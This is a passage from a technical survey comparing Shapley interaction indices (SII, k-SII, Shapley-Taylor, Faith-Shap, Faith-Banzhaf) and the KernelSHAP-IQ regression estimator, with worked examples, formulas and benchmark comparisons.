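At order 2, for example, player 1's score is 27 − (56 + 20 + 20)/2 = −21. The scores do not approach their final values steadily as the order increases. Pairs other than {1,2} have no coefficient of their own, but they score 20 at order 2 and −10 at order 3.

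### Interaction distribution, which leads to Shapley-Taylor

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, kept efficiency and dropped recursion. Their additional axiom, interaction distribution, concerns games with a single nonzero Möbius coefficient. If that coefficient belongs to a group U, every smaller group inside U with fewer than k members must score zero. For groups larger than k, this sets a = 0 in the equation for k = 2, and efficiency then determines b. In general, the groups of size k inside U share its coefficient equally:

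$$\text{ST}_k(T)=\begin{cases}m(T) & \text{if } |T|<k,\\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{U\supseteq T} m(U)\Big/\binom{|U|}{k} & \text{if } |T|=k.\end{cases}$$

At order 2, each of the six pairs in the running example gets 10 from the four-player coefficient, so the pair {1,2} scores 36 + 10 = 46 and every other pair scores 10. Single players keep only their own coefficients.

The highest-order scores are also averages of discrete derivatives, with each pair's derivative evaluated at the coalition of players who come before both members in a random ordering. That coalition tends to be small. For {1,2}, it is empty with probability 1/2 and is {3}, {4} or {3,4} with probability 1/6 each, so the score is (5/6) × 36 + (1/6) × 96 = 46. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that efficiency and interaction distribution still hold when the orderings are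 not equally likely, so the uniqueness result requires symmetry.

The Shapley-Taylor index is named after the Taylor series, which expresses a function in terms of its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. Let g(x) be the expected value of v when each player is present independently with probability x. In the expansion of g around x = 0, where no player is present, the scores below order k are the ordinary terms and the scores of order k make up the remainder.

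Here are all the order-2 scores for the running example.

| Group | SII | Banzhaf interaction | 2-SII | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 27 | 19.5 | −21 | −6 |
| {2} | 21 | 13.5 | −27 | −12 |
| {3} and {4}, each | 15 | 7.5 | −15 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 56 | 51 | 56 | 46 |
| Each other pair | 20 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Sum | 234 | 174 | 78 | 78 |

The two efficient indices differ only in how they distribute the four-player coefficient. 2-SII gives 20 to each of the six pairs and −15 to each of the four players, for a total of 120 − 60 = 60. Shapley-Taylor gives 10 to each pair and nothing to the players. Without these shares, both columns contain only the Möbius coefficients −6, −12, 0, 0 and 36. Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that if no group larger than k has a nonzero coefficient, k-SII and Shapley-Taylor both return the Möbius coefficients. The two indices can therefore differ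 only in games with interactions above the order of the explanation.

### The case against SII

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that SII exaggerates interactions. In their example, three binary features each add 1 to a model's output, and the output rises by a further c when all three are present. One would expect each of the three pairs to get c/3, as under Shapley-Taylor, but SII gives each pair c/2. The excess grows with the size of the group, because SII gives each of the u(u − 1)/2 pairs in a group of u players 1/(u − 1) of the group's coefficient, for a total of u/2 times the coefficient.

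2-SII restores the total by lowering the scores of single players, sometimes enough to give them the wrong sign. In the three-feature model, each feature scores 1 − c/6 by the paper's own formula, although the paper prints 1 − c/3. When c is above 6, features that always raise the output get negative scores. Similarly, players 3 and 4 in the running example score −15 each, although they never lower v. In general, each member of a group of u players gets 1/u − 1/2 times the group's coefficient. This factor is negative for every group larger than two and approaches −1/2 as the group grows.

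The 2-SII scores can be combined to give the Shapley value. Player 3's score of −15 plus half of each of its three pair scores of 20 is 15, which is its Shapley value. But every index that satisfies the four axioms has this property, including Shapley-Taylor, so it is no reason to prefer 2-SII. A user who looks only at the single-player scores will still be misled.

The second objection is weaker. Consider a majority vote among three players, where v is 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. SII gives each pair a score of 0 and the triple a score of −2, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find unintuitive for a game that is all about cooperation. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives each pair 1/3. But SII's score of 0 is the average of a pair's joint effect when the third player is absent, which is 1 because both are needed for a majority, and when the third is present, which is −1 because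 either one would be enough. The triple's score of −2 is its Möbius coefficient, and Shapley-Taylor at order 3 gives the triple the same score.

Fumagalli and colleagues also see an advantage in the fact that SII scores don't depend on the order k. The SII score of {1,2} is 56 at any order, while its Shapley-Taylor score falls from 46 at order 2 to 36 at order 3. This helps someone who reports SII itself, but not someone who reports k-SII, whose score for the same pair goes from 56 to 26 to 36 as k increases.

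### The case against Shapley-Taylor

Tsai and colleagues criticize interaction distribution for favoring the highest order at the expense of the others. At order 2, a player's score is v({i}) − v(∅), however much the player contributes to larger coalitions, and all remaining value is assigned to pairs. In the running example, players 3 and 4 score zero, although removing either one would lower v(N) by 60.

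Dhamdhere and colleagues intended this separation. Each score below order k reflects only an interaction of its own size, and only the order-k scores mix different sizes. Raising k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. The lower-order scores also take little computation to calculate exactly. When k = 2, the single-player scores require only n + 1 evaluations of v. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) presents the efficiency axiom as the index's main attraction, but k-SII also satisfies it.

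Tsai and colleagues illustrate their criticism with two 11-player games in which only coalition size matters. In the first, a team of s ≥ 2 people produces s, minus 0.2 for every pair on the team, while one person alone produces nothing. They argue that sensible scores would be about 1 for each person and −0.2 for each pair. In the second, members of a family build wind turbines. The cost per turbine falls as they build more, so pair scores should be positive, but the first turbine is free if only one member takes part. The first row gives their plain SII results converted to 2-SII.

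| Index | Team: single | Team: pair | Turbines: single | Turbines: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-SII | 0.5 | −0.1 | 2.14 | −0.12 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.29 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.01 | −0.21 | 1.65 | 0.09 |

Shapley-Taylor does worst in both games. In the first, all its scores are zero because a person working alone produces nothing and the full team of 11 happens to produce nothing too. In the second, the free turbine gives each player a score of 3, or 33 in total. Since v(N) is 17, the pair scores must be negative.

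2-SII has the right signs in the first game but not in the second, for a related reason. When only coalition size matters, averaging a pair's derivatives with equal weight on each size cancels most terms, leaving the marginal contribution of the last player to join minus that of the first, divided by n − 1. In such games, SII therefore ignores v for all coalitions of size 2 to n − 2, and the pair scores of Shapley-Taylor depend only on v({i}) and v(N). Both are sensitive to an unusual payoff for a player acting alone, which barely affects the Banzhaf index because most coalitions are of medium size.

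The Banzhaf index gives the right pair scores in both games, but its single-player scores are ordinary Banzhaf values, which are not adjusted for the pairs. In the first game, a person's score of 0.01 and pair scores of −0.21 make teamwork look as if it can only do harm, although every team of two to ten people produces something. Tsai and colleagues designed these games to motivate Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, which fit player and pair scores together so that their sums approximate v across all coalitions.

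## Faithful indices, or fitting a polynomial to the game

KernelSHAP approximates a game by an additive function, and the coefficients of the best fit are the Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues extend this regression to include a term for every group of up to k players, and use each term's fitted coefficient as the group's score. They call such an index faithful because the scores of all the groups inside a coalition add up to an approximation of that coalition's value.

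### The regression

Give every group T of at most k players a score E(T), including a constant E(∅), and choose the scores to solve

$$\min_{E}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Big(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le k}E(T)\Big)^2 .$$

The column for T has a 1 in the row of every coalition that contains T and a 0 elsewhere. With k = 1 and the right weights, this is the regression problem behind KernelSHAP or Kernel Banzhaf. With k = n there are as many columns as coalitions, so the fit is exact whatever the weights, and the scores are the Möbius coefficients. For k between 1 and n, the polynomial usually cannot match v everywhere, and the weights determine where it fits best. An infinite weight on a coalition forces an exact fit there. Tsai and colleagues allow infinite weights only on the empty and full coalitions.

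The running example at order 2 is small enough to solve by hand. Scores for players 1 and 2 and their pair can reproduce the three smaller coefficients exactly, so only the four-player coefficient of 60 needs approximating. By symmetry, that coefficient adds the same amount a to every player's score and the same amount b to every pair's. An exact fit at the full coalition requires 4a + 6b = 60, the equation that the four axioms left without a unique solution. On smaller coalitions the four-player term is zero, but the approximation gives a for one player, 2a + b for two and 3a + 3b for three. With the Shapley kernel as weights, the total squared error is

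$$a^2+\tfrac34(2a+b)^2+(3a+3b)^2,$$

and its minimum under the constraint is at a = −12 and b = 18.

The minimum error is 495. The 2-SII scores, which use a = −15 and b = 20, give 525, and the Shapley-Taylor scores, with a = 0 and b = 10, give 975. The best additive fit, which has no pair terms, has an error of 5,031. In this game, adding pair terms therefore reduces the error far more than choosing Faith-Shap over 2-SII does.

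### Two free parameters

The axioms determine most of the weighting. Symmetry holds exactly when μ depends only on coalition size. The dummy axiom is much more restrictive. Tsai and colleagues prove that finite weights compatible with both have only two free parameters. Scale the weights to add up to 1, and let $c_i$ be the total weight of the coalitions that contain i given players. Then $c_1$ and $c_2$ determine all the rest:

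$$c_i=\prod_{j=0}^{i-1}\frac{c_1(c_1-c_2)+j\,(c_2-c_1^2)}{(c_1-c_2)+j\,(c_2-c_1^2)},\qquad \mu(S)=\sum_{i=|S|}^{n}(-1)^{i-|S|}\binom{n-|S|}{i-|S|}c_i .$$

For $c_2>c_1^2$, the products in the formula are the moments of a beta distribution. The weight of S is then the probability of getting S if we draw w from that distribution and let each player join independently with probability w. If $c_2=c_1^2$, w is a fixed number. The regression with w equal to 1/4 or 3/4 gave scores that were all wrong by the same constant because this two-point distribution is not a beta distribution. Even a player who does nothing can receive that constant. The regression with uniform w, which does follow a beta distribution, returned a proper semivalue.

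One more axiom selects a single index. When there are at least three players, 2-efficiency, in a version extended to groups, forces uniform weights, which gives Faith-Banzhaf, with $c_1=1/2$ and $c_2=1/4$. Efficiency instead requires infinite weight on the empty and full coalitions. Together with symmetry and the dummy axiom, it forces the Shapley kernel on all the others, which gives Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap is a limiting case of the same family. As both parameters of the beta distribution approach zero, nearly all the weight moves to the empty and full coalitions, and the other weights approach the proportions of the Shapley kernel.

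Faith-Shap is unique only among indices that solve such a regression, since k-SII and Shapley-Taylor satisfy the same four axioms. Faithfulness is thus an additional axiom, like recursion or interaction distribution. Its practical advantage is that a user can measure how well the scores reproduce v. But the best fit under the Shapley kernel may not be the best fit on the coalitions that matter to the user. For images, where nearly full coalitions may matter more, Tsai and colleagues suggest weights that increase with size, for example ten times as much weight on the full coalition as on one missing a single player. Such an index does not satisfy efficiency exactly.

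### The scores in the running example

Both indices have formulas in terms of Möbius coefficients. Tsai and colleagues derived the one for Faith-Shap:

$$\text{FS}_k(T)=m(T)+(-1)^{k-|T|}\frac{|T|}{k+|T|}\binom{k}{|T|}\sum_{\substack{U\supset T\\ |U|>k}}\frac{\binom{|U|-1}{k}}{\binom{|U|+k-1}{k+|T|}}\,m(U).$$

Each group keeps its own coefficient and receives a share of every coefficient that is too large for the polynomial. For a pair in the running example at order 2, the share of the four-player term is (1/2) × (3/5) = 0.3, or 18. For a single player it is −(1/3) × 2 × (3/10) = −0.2, or −12. These match the direct solution. For Faith-Banzhaf, the formula is

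$$\text{FB}_k(T)=m(T)+(-1)^{k-|T|}\sum_{\substack{U\supset T\\ |U|>k}}\binom{|U|-|T|-1}{k-|T|}\frac{m(U)}{2^{|U|-|T|}} .$$

| Group | Faith-Shap, k = 2 | Faith-Banzhaf, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 11.25 |
| {1} | −18 | −21 |
| {2} | −24 | −27 |
| {3} and {4}, each | −12 | −15 |
| {1,2} | 54 | 51 |
| Each other pair | 18 | 15 |
| Sum without the constant | 78 | 48 |

Faith-Banzhaf does not fit the empty and full coalitions exactly. It predicts 11.25 for the empty coalition, whose value is 0, and 59.25 for the full coalition, whose value is 78.

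For groups of the largest size, k, both indices are averages of discrete derivatives. Faith-Banzhaf's scores for these groups equal the Banzhaf interaction index. For a pair in the running example, Faith-Shap puts total weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on coalitions of sizes 0, 1 and 2. SII puts 1/3 on each size, and the Banzhaf index puts 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In general, Faith-Shap's weights come from drawing x from a Beta(k,k) distribution and including each player outside the group with probability x. As k grows, this distribution concentrates around 1/2, so Faith-Shap's top-order scores become more like Banzhaf scores.

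Like 2-SII, Faith-Shap can give a player the wrong sign. Players 3 and 4 score −12 each, although neither ever lowers v. The formula shows how far this can go. At order 2, a coefficient c that belongs to a group of u > 2 players adds

$$\frac{6c}{u(u+1)}\ \text{ to each pair in the group and }\ -\frac{2(u-2)\,c}{u(u+1)}\ \text{ to each player.}$$

Under Faith-Shap, a single player's share is never below −1/5 and shrinks toward zero for large groups. For a group of ten, it is about −0.15, compared with −0.4 under 2-SII. The pair scores together never exceed three times the coefficient, while under SII their total grows in proportion to u. In Dhamdhere and colleagues' model with three binary features, however, Faith-Shap gives the same scores as 2-SII, so their criticism of the single-feature scores also applies to Faith-Shap.

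### Older polynomial approximations of games

The Faith-Banzhaf index existed before it had that name. Hammer and Holzman solved the uniform-weight problem for pairs in 1992. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens solved it for every k in 2000 and proved the link to the Banzhaf interaction index. Tsai and colleagues rely on this work for their formula, and add the axioms, the general weighting theorem and the Shapley-weighted version.

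In Marichal and Mathonet's weighted version, each player i is present independently with probability $p_i$. The formula is the same as for Faith-Banzhaf, except that the product of $p_i$ over the players in U but not in T replaces $2^{-(|U|-|T|)}$. For the pair {1,2} at order 2, this gives $36+60\,p_3p_4$, which is 51 when both probabilities are 1/2 and 84.6 when both are 0.9. In the three-player majority vote, a pair's score is 1 − 2p, where p is the third player's probability of being present. If all players have the same probability, these weights satisfy symmetry and belong to the two-parameter family, with $c_2=c_1^2$. If the probabilities differ, the weights still satisfy the dummy axiom but not symmetry.

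Because players join independently, replacing each presence $x_i$ with $x_i-p_i$ and using products of these as columns makes the columns uncorrelated. Each coefficient is then the same at every order k and equals the weighted Banzhaf interaction score of its group. The lower-order scores depend on k only because of the conversion back to columns of zeros and ones. For player 3 in the running example, the centered coefficient is the Banzhaf value, 7.5, which is the player's effect in an average coalition. The Faith-Banzhaf score of −15 is the effect the fitted polynomial predicts when player 3 joins the empty coalition. Adding half the sum of the player's three pair scores, 45/2, to −15 gives 7.5 again.

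### Eleven players and the sign of a pair

The difference between the indices is clearest in Tsai and colleagues' example with 11 people, where every pair on a team lowers that team's output by p. The previous comparison used p = 0.2. With p = 0.1, the indices disagree even about whether two people help or hinder each other.

| Index, k = 2 | Single, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Single, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
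|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.113 | 0.009 | −0.213 |
| SII | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

If a person working alone produced 1 instead of 0, the game would have only single-player and pair terms, and each pair's coefficient would be −p. Because the indices are linear, the actual payoff of 0 shifts each index's pair score by the same amount for both values of p. The shift is 0.2 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.1 for SII, 0.009 for Faith-Shap and −0.013 for the two Banzhaf indices. When p = 0.1, this cancels the negative pair effect for SII and reverses its sign for Shapley-Taylor.

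The wind-turbine game gives a similar result. Faith-Shap scores each person at 1.20 and each pair at 0.07, and Faith-Banzhaf gives 1.19 and 0.09, so both give pairs the expected positive score, while 2-SII and Shapley-Taylor do not. In their text, Tsai and colleagues credit only the two Banzhaf indices with this result, but their table shows a positive score for Faith-Shap too. Both games are almost exactly sums of single-player and pair terms, apart from one unusual payoff. A pairwise regression should do well on such games, so they show that Faith-Shap is robust to an outlier, but not that it handles strong interactions among many players.

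### Scores that change with k

A common objection is that a group's faithful score depends on the largest order in the explanation. In the running example, Faith-Shap's scores change with that order as follows.

| Group | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 27 | −18 | −3 | −6 |
| {3} | 15 | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| {1,2} | | 54 | 24 | 36 |
| {3,4} | | 18 | −12 | 0 |

Tsai and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because an efficient index has to divide a fixed total among whichever groups are available. That is a fair argument, and k-SII and Shapley-Taylor scores also change with k. But the score of the pair {3,4} goes from positive to negative to zero as k changes, even though the game stays the same. A pair's score at order 2 is therefore best read as part of a pairwise summary of the game, and it would be a mistake to compare it with a score from an order-3 explanation.

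The quality of the fit can guide the choice of k. For independent players, Marichal and Mathonet show that the share of v's variance explained at order k is the sum of squared, normalized interaction scores over all groups of up to k players. In the running example with uniform weights, single players explain 36% of the variance, adding pairs raises the share to 85%, and adding triples raises it to 97%. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which explains how a model's hyperparameters affect its performance, uses a Shapley-weighted version of this measure with Faith-Shap. In its applications, low orders were mostly enough for a very high score, although higher-order interactions were present. The measure never falls as k increases, so a user has to look for the order at which it levels off.

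Another objection is that the scores of groups smaller than k have no known simple formula in terms of discrete derivatives, as Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) point out in *SHAP-IQ*. Faith-Shap satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, so these scores must still be weighted sums of discrete derivatives, and for a small game we can work out the weights from the Möbius formula. For player 1 at order 2, the total weights on marginal contributions to coalitions of sizes 0 to 3 are 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The average marginal contributions at those sizes are −6, 6, 18 and 90, so player 1's score is −4.2 + 2.4 + 1.8 − 18 = −18.

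The negative weight matters more than the missing formula, because it means that the score is not an average of marginal contributions. If only v(N) rises, every player's own score falls, because the pair scores rise by more than the total does. Faith-Shap's single-player scores therefore cannot be used to rank the players by importance, and the ordinary Shapley values are better for that purpose.

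### Estimating the scores from a sample

Tsai and colleagues sample m coalitions in the same way as KernelSHAP and solve

$$\min_E\ \frac1m\sum_{\text{sampled }S}\Big(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le k}E(T)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_T|E(T)|$$

subject to E(∅) = v(∅) and the requirement that all the scores, including the constant, add up to v(N). The definition of the estimator has no penalty. Tsai and colleagues add the lasso term in their experiments, with λ set to 0.001 for text and 0.000001 for tabular data. It helps when there are many columns and few real interactions.

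The penalty also changes what the regression estimates, so with a fixed λ the estimator is not consistent, although the bias may be negligible when λ is as small as in the experiments. The constraint fixes the sum of the scores, so the penalty can reduce the sum of their absolute values only by reducing the cancellation between positive and negative scores. In the running example at order 2, even with all coalitions included in their kernel proportions, λ = 1 raises every single-player score by 3.3 and lowers every pair score by 2.2, so the pair {1,2} gets 51.8 instead of 54. If the game had only its four-player term, any λ above about 3.6 would give 10 to each pair and 0 to each player, which are the Shapley-Taylor scores.

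Tsai and colleagues measured how many evaluations of v it took to bring the average squared error of each index's pair scores below 0.001. In the text task, they explained a BERT language model's predictions for short IMDB movie reviews, with 15 words as players. In the tabular task, they explained a tree model's predictions on bank-marketing data with 17 features.

| Index and estimator | Movie reviews | Bank marketing |
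|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, lasso regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor, permutation sampling | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| SII, permutation sampling | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Faith-Shap needed about a third to a twelfth as many evaluations as the others. But the error for each index is the distance from that index's own exact scores, so the table compares three combinations of an index and an estimator. The results don't show how much of Faith-Shap's advantage comes from regression and how much from its scores possibly being easier to estimate. The comparison also leaves out the single-player scores. The threshold is reasonable but not strict. It corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 per pair, while the strongest pairs in the published movie-review examples score between about 0.25 and 0.8.

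The SHAP-IQ experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the estimator, because they estimate the same Faith-Shap scores both by regression and by SHAP-IQ, a sampling method that extends maximum sample reuse to interactions. Regression was more accurate for triples on a language model with 14-word inputs, while SHAP-IQ was more accurate for pairs on synthetic games with 30 players. Those games are sums of 50 terms for random groups of all sizes, so a pairwise polynomial probably leaves much of v unexplained, and the unexplained part acts as noise in the regression. In Tsai and colleagues' synthetic tests, with 70 and 90 players but groups of at most five and ten, the lasso regression did better than permutation sampling did for the other two indices.

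The SHAP-IQ paper applies its method only to Faith-Shap's top-order scores because it has no formula for the smaller groups, and the resulting estimates do not preserve efficiency for this index. The regression estimates all orders together and enforces efficiency through the constraint. But it cannot estimate a few selected scores on their own, because leaving out a column changes the meaning of the remaining coefficients.

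The Möbius formula makes exact computation practical for up to about 20 players if v is quick to evaluate. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the fact that a coefficient's share depends only on the sizes of the two groups involved. Its algorithm processes the players one at a time while keeping track of those two sizes. With 14 players and k = 3, it took 25 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for an existing software package. With 20 players it took eight seconds, while the package ran out of memory. These times exclude the $2^n$ required evaluations of v, which usually take the most time. Thies and colleagues avoid evaluating v that many times by applying the Möbius approach to a tree model fitted to a sample.

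### What is known about the accuracy of the fit

Tsai and colleagues left accuracy guarantees for the sampled regression to future work. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, now give one for a regression with any chosen set of groups. Let d be the number of players plus the number of groups in the polynomial, which is 120 for 15 players and all their pairs. If the algorithm samples coalitions by leverage score, then

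$$m=O\!\left(d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}\right)$$

evaluations are enough for the weighted squared error over all coalitions to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem extends the guarantee for additive fits in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), the paper that introduced Leverage SHAP. It covers sampling with and without pairs, but not the lasso penalty.

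No closed formula is known for the leverage scores of polynomials of order above 1, but symmetry makes it possible to compute them numerically when the polynomial includes all groups up to size k. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco found that these scores differed little from those of the additive model, and they recommend using the additive scores instead.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem bounds the error of the fitted polynomial, not of the individual scores. Two sets of scores can fit almost equally well and still differ noticeably. In the running example, the 2-SII scores have a weighted error only 6% above Faith-Shap's minimum, but they give player 3 a score of −15 instead of −12. A guarantee with ε = 0.06 would therefore not rule out a 25% error in that score. For additive fits, the Leverage SHAP paper converts its guarantee into a bound on the Shapley values. That bound gets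 worse as the additive fit gets worse, and in the paper's experiments all the regression-based estimators also became less accurate.

Faith-Banzhaf is easier to analyze. With uniform weights, the centered columns are orthogonal and every coalition has the same leverage score at every order, so uniform sampling is leverage sampling, as in Kernel Banzhaf. The error of the fit also bounds the errors in the scores. At order 2, the squared error of a pair's score is at most 16 times the amount by which the sampled fit's average squared error exceeds the minimum.

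## KernelSHAP-IQ, or recovering the Shapley interaction index by regression

KernelSHAP works because the Shapley values solve a regression. The Banzhaf interaction index also solves one, but for a long time the Shapley interaction index (SII) was known only as an average of discrete derivatives. Extending KernelSHAP to groups therefore meant switching to a different index, which is how Faith-Shap came about. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues found a regression for SII itself, proved that it works for pairs, and turned it into an estimator.

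### An approximation that grows one order at a time

Assume that v(∅) = 0, which we can arrange by subtracting v(∅) from every value. The k-SII scores of the groups inside a coalition S add up to an approximation of v(S):

$$\hat v_k(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S,\ 1\le|T|\le k}\Phi_k(T).$$

At order 1 this is the sum of the members' Shapley values. Each further order changes the approximation as follows:

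$$\hat v_k(S)=\hat v_{k-1}(S)+\sum_{|T|=k}\lambda(k,|T\cap S|)\,\text{SII}(T),\qquad \lambda(k,r)=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\binom rj B_{k-j},$$

where the B's are the Bernoulli numbers from the definition of k-SII. For pairs, λ is 0 if neither or both members are in S and −1/2 if exactly one is. A pair wholly inside the coalition adds nothing, because 2-SII takes half of the pair's score from each member. When only one member is present, only that deduction remains. The order-2 approximation therefore equals the order-1 approximation minus half the SII score of every pair that the coalition splits.

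In the running example, the order-1 approximation for {1,2} is 27 + 21 = 48. This coalition splits four pairs, each with an SII score of 20, so the order-2 approximation is 48 − 80/2 = 8. The true value is 18. The order-3 approximation is also 8 because the contributions of the four triples cancel. The order-4 approximation is exact.

### The second regression

To estimate the pair scores, Fumagalli and colleagues treat them as unknowns in this formula. First compute the residual r(S), which is v(S) minus the sum of the members' Shapley values. Then choose a score $x_{ij}$ for every pair to solve

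$$\min_x\sum_{0<|S|<n}\mu_2(|S|)\Big(r(S)+\tfrac12\sum_{\{i,j\}\text{ split by }S}x_{ij}\Big)^2.$$

The weights for order k are

$$\mu_k(s)=\begin{cases}\dbinom{n-2k}{s-k}^{-1} & \text{if } k\le s\le n-k,\\[6pt] M & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where M is a very large number. For k = 1 this is the Shapley kernel, with M on the empty and full coalitions. For k = 2, M also applies to coalitions of one player and of all players but one. With ten players, a coalition of two then has 20 times the weight of a coalition of five. The theorem is that for n ≥ 4, the solution approaches the pairwise SII scores as M goes to infinity.

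The binomial weights come from the formula for SII. Each order-k score is a weighted sum of the values v(S), and the coefficient of v(S) depends on the size of S and on how many of the group's members are in S. For a fixed S of middle size, these coefficients share a factor across all groups that is proportional to $1/\binom{n-2k}{s-k}$. In the least-squares solution, the weight of the row for S is also a common factor across all groups, so the two should match.

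That argument only suggests the weights. The proof for pairs uses the fact that each entry of the regression's matrix $X^\top WX$ depends only on how many players two pairs share, which can be zero, one or two. The matrix and its inverse therefore each contain just three distinct numbers. Fumagalli and colleagues calculated the inverse, let M grow, and checked that every v(S) ends up with its SII coefficient.

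The table lists each coalition in the running example with its complement. The last column gives the correction that the fitted scores produce, which is minus half the sum of the SII scores of the pairs split between the coalition and its complement.

| Coalition and complement | Residual | Residual of complement | Mean | Fitted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2,3,4} | −33 | −63 | −48 | −48 |
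| {2} and {1,3,4} | −33 | −63 | −48 | −48 |
| {3} and {1,2,4} | −15 | −45 | −30 | −30 |
| {4} and {1,2,3} | −15 | −45 | −30 | −30 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | −30 | −30 | −30 | −40 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | −48 | −48 | −48 | −58 |
| {1,4} and {2,3} | −48 | −48 | −48 | −58 |

In KernelSHAP, the large weight on the full coalition amounts to an exact constraint. At order 2 it cannot, because a coalition and its complement split the same pairs and so receive the same correction. The residuals of {1} and {2,3,4} are −33 and −63, and no single correction matches both. The best compromise is their mean of −48, and as M grows the fit moves toward it. The large weight could still be replaced by exact constraints on these means, one for each player:

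$$\sum_{j\ne i}x_{ij}=-\big[r(\{i\})+r(N\setminus\{i\})\big].$$

These constraints are always compatible with each other, and they give the same limit.

In the running example, the constraints require the pair scores to sum to 96 for each of players 1 and 2, and to 60 for each of players 3 and 4. By symmetry, the four pairs that link {1,2} with {3,4} have the same score b, so {1,2} scores 96 − 2b and {3,4} scores 60 − 2b. The two-player coalitions then determine b. Their errors are 2b − 30 for {1,2} and {3,4}, and 30 − b for the other four. The sum of squared errors is smallest at b = 20, which gives scores of 56 for {1,2} and 20 for every other pair, exactly as in SII.

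### What "optimal" means here

Fumagalli and colleagues describe SII as giving an optimal approximation of the game. Faith-Shap's approximation is also optimal, but under different weights, so their predictions can differ. In the running example, the coalition {1,2} has value 18, while 2-SII predicts 8 and Faith-Shap predicts 12. The table shows how far each approximation is above or below the true value in this example, where the error depends only on coalition size.

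| Coalition size | Error of 2-SII | Error of Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | −12 |
| 2 | −10 | −6 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 |

The squared errors over all coalitions of one or three players total 1,800 for 2-SII and 1,872 for Faith-Shap. The second regression puts nearly all its weight on these sizes, so 2-SII fits better under that weighting. Faith-Shap uses the Shapley kernel throughout, and it fits these coalitions slightly worse but coalitions of two players better.

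The second regression chooses the best pair scores after the first has fixed the player scores at the Shapley values. If we fitted both together with the second regression's weights, the player scores would generally change. For example, in a four-player game that is worth 60 whenever players 1, 2 and 3 are all present, the joint fit would give player 4 a score of −7.5, although this player has no effect and a Shapley value of 0. So 2-SII is not generally the best pairwise polynomial under any single set of weights that the method uses. The optimality result is therefore a weak reason to prefer SII as an explanation. It is mainly useful because it lets people who already want SII estimate it by regression.

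### What is proved and what is conjectured

The result for order 1 holds for every game with at least two players, and the result for order 2 holds for every game with at least four. The order-1 result includes a proof that replacing KernelSHAP's constraint with a large weight gives the Shapley values as that weight tends to infinity, which Lundberg and Lee had argued only informally.

For higher orders, Fumagalli and colleagues state two conjectures, both for n ≥ 2k. The first is a formula for the inverse of $X^\top WX$ as M goes to infinity. Its entry for two groups that share c players is

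$$\frac{(-1)^{k-c}}{n-k+1}\binom{n-k}{k-c}^{-1}.$$

The second is that the regression then yields the right SII coefficients for coalitions of sizes k to n − k. At order 3 and above, the large weight gives the wrong coefficients for smaller and larger coalitions. The method therefore sets these coalitions' residuals to zero in the regression and adds their contributions directly from the known SII formula. With 14 players and k = 3, this applies to the 210 coalitions of 1, 2, 12 or 13 players. Fumagalli and colleagues suspect that using different large weights for different sizes could make this correction unnecessary.

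They checked both conjectures numerically for up to 11 players and every order up to n/2. For the second, the mean squared error against exact SII scores was below $10^{-10}$ on ten random games of 1,000 terms each. No proof of either seems to have appeared since, so the consistency of KernelSHAP-IQ for triples and larger groups is still an empirical finding. The practical risk is small, because the numerical agreement is too close to be an accident at the sizes tested.

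### The algorithm

KernelSHAP-IQ evaluates v on one sample of coalitions and uses it for every order:

1. Draw coalitions from KernelSHAP's distribution, in which size s has probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), and evaluate v on them.
2. Fit the player scores, as in KernelSHAP.
3. Subtract the fitted values from v and fit the pair scores to the residuals, with the order-2 weights.
4. For each higher order, subtract again, then combine a regression on the middle sizes with the direct formula for the rest.
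5. Convert the SII estimates to k-SII, if the user wants scores that satisfy efficiency.

In steps 2 to 4, the regression weights also correct for the sampling probabilities. M is set to one million.

The sampling step uses what Fumagalli and colleagues call the border trick. If the expected number of sampled coalitions of a given size exceeds the number that exist, the algorithm evaluates all of them instead of sampling. It works inward from the smallest and largest coalitions. With 14 players and a budget of 2,000, it covers sizes 1, 2, 12 and 13 completely and samples from the other sizes. This matters more in KernelSHAP-IQ than in KernelSHAP because the order-2 regression depends heavily on coalitions of one player and of all but one.

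### A single regression for all orders

Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a simpler version, which they call inconsistent KernelSHAP-IQ. It fits the scores of all groups of up to k players in one regression, weighted by the Shapley kernel. The player scores converge to the Shapley values, but the interaction scores do not converge to SII.

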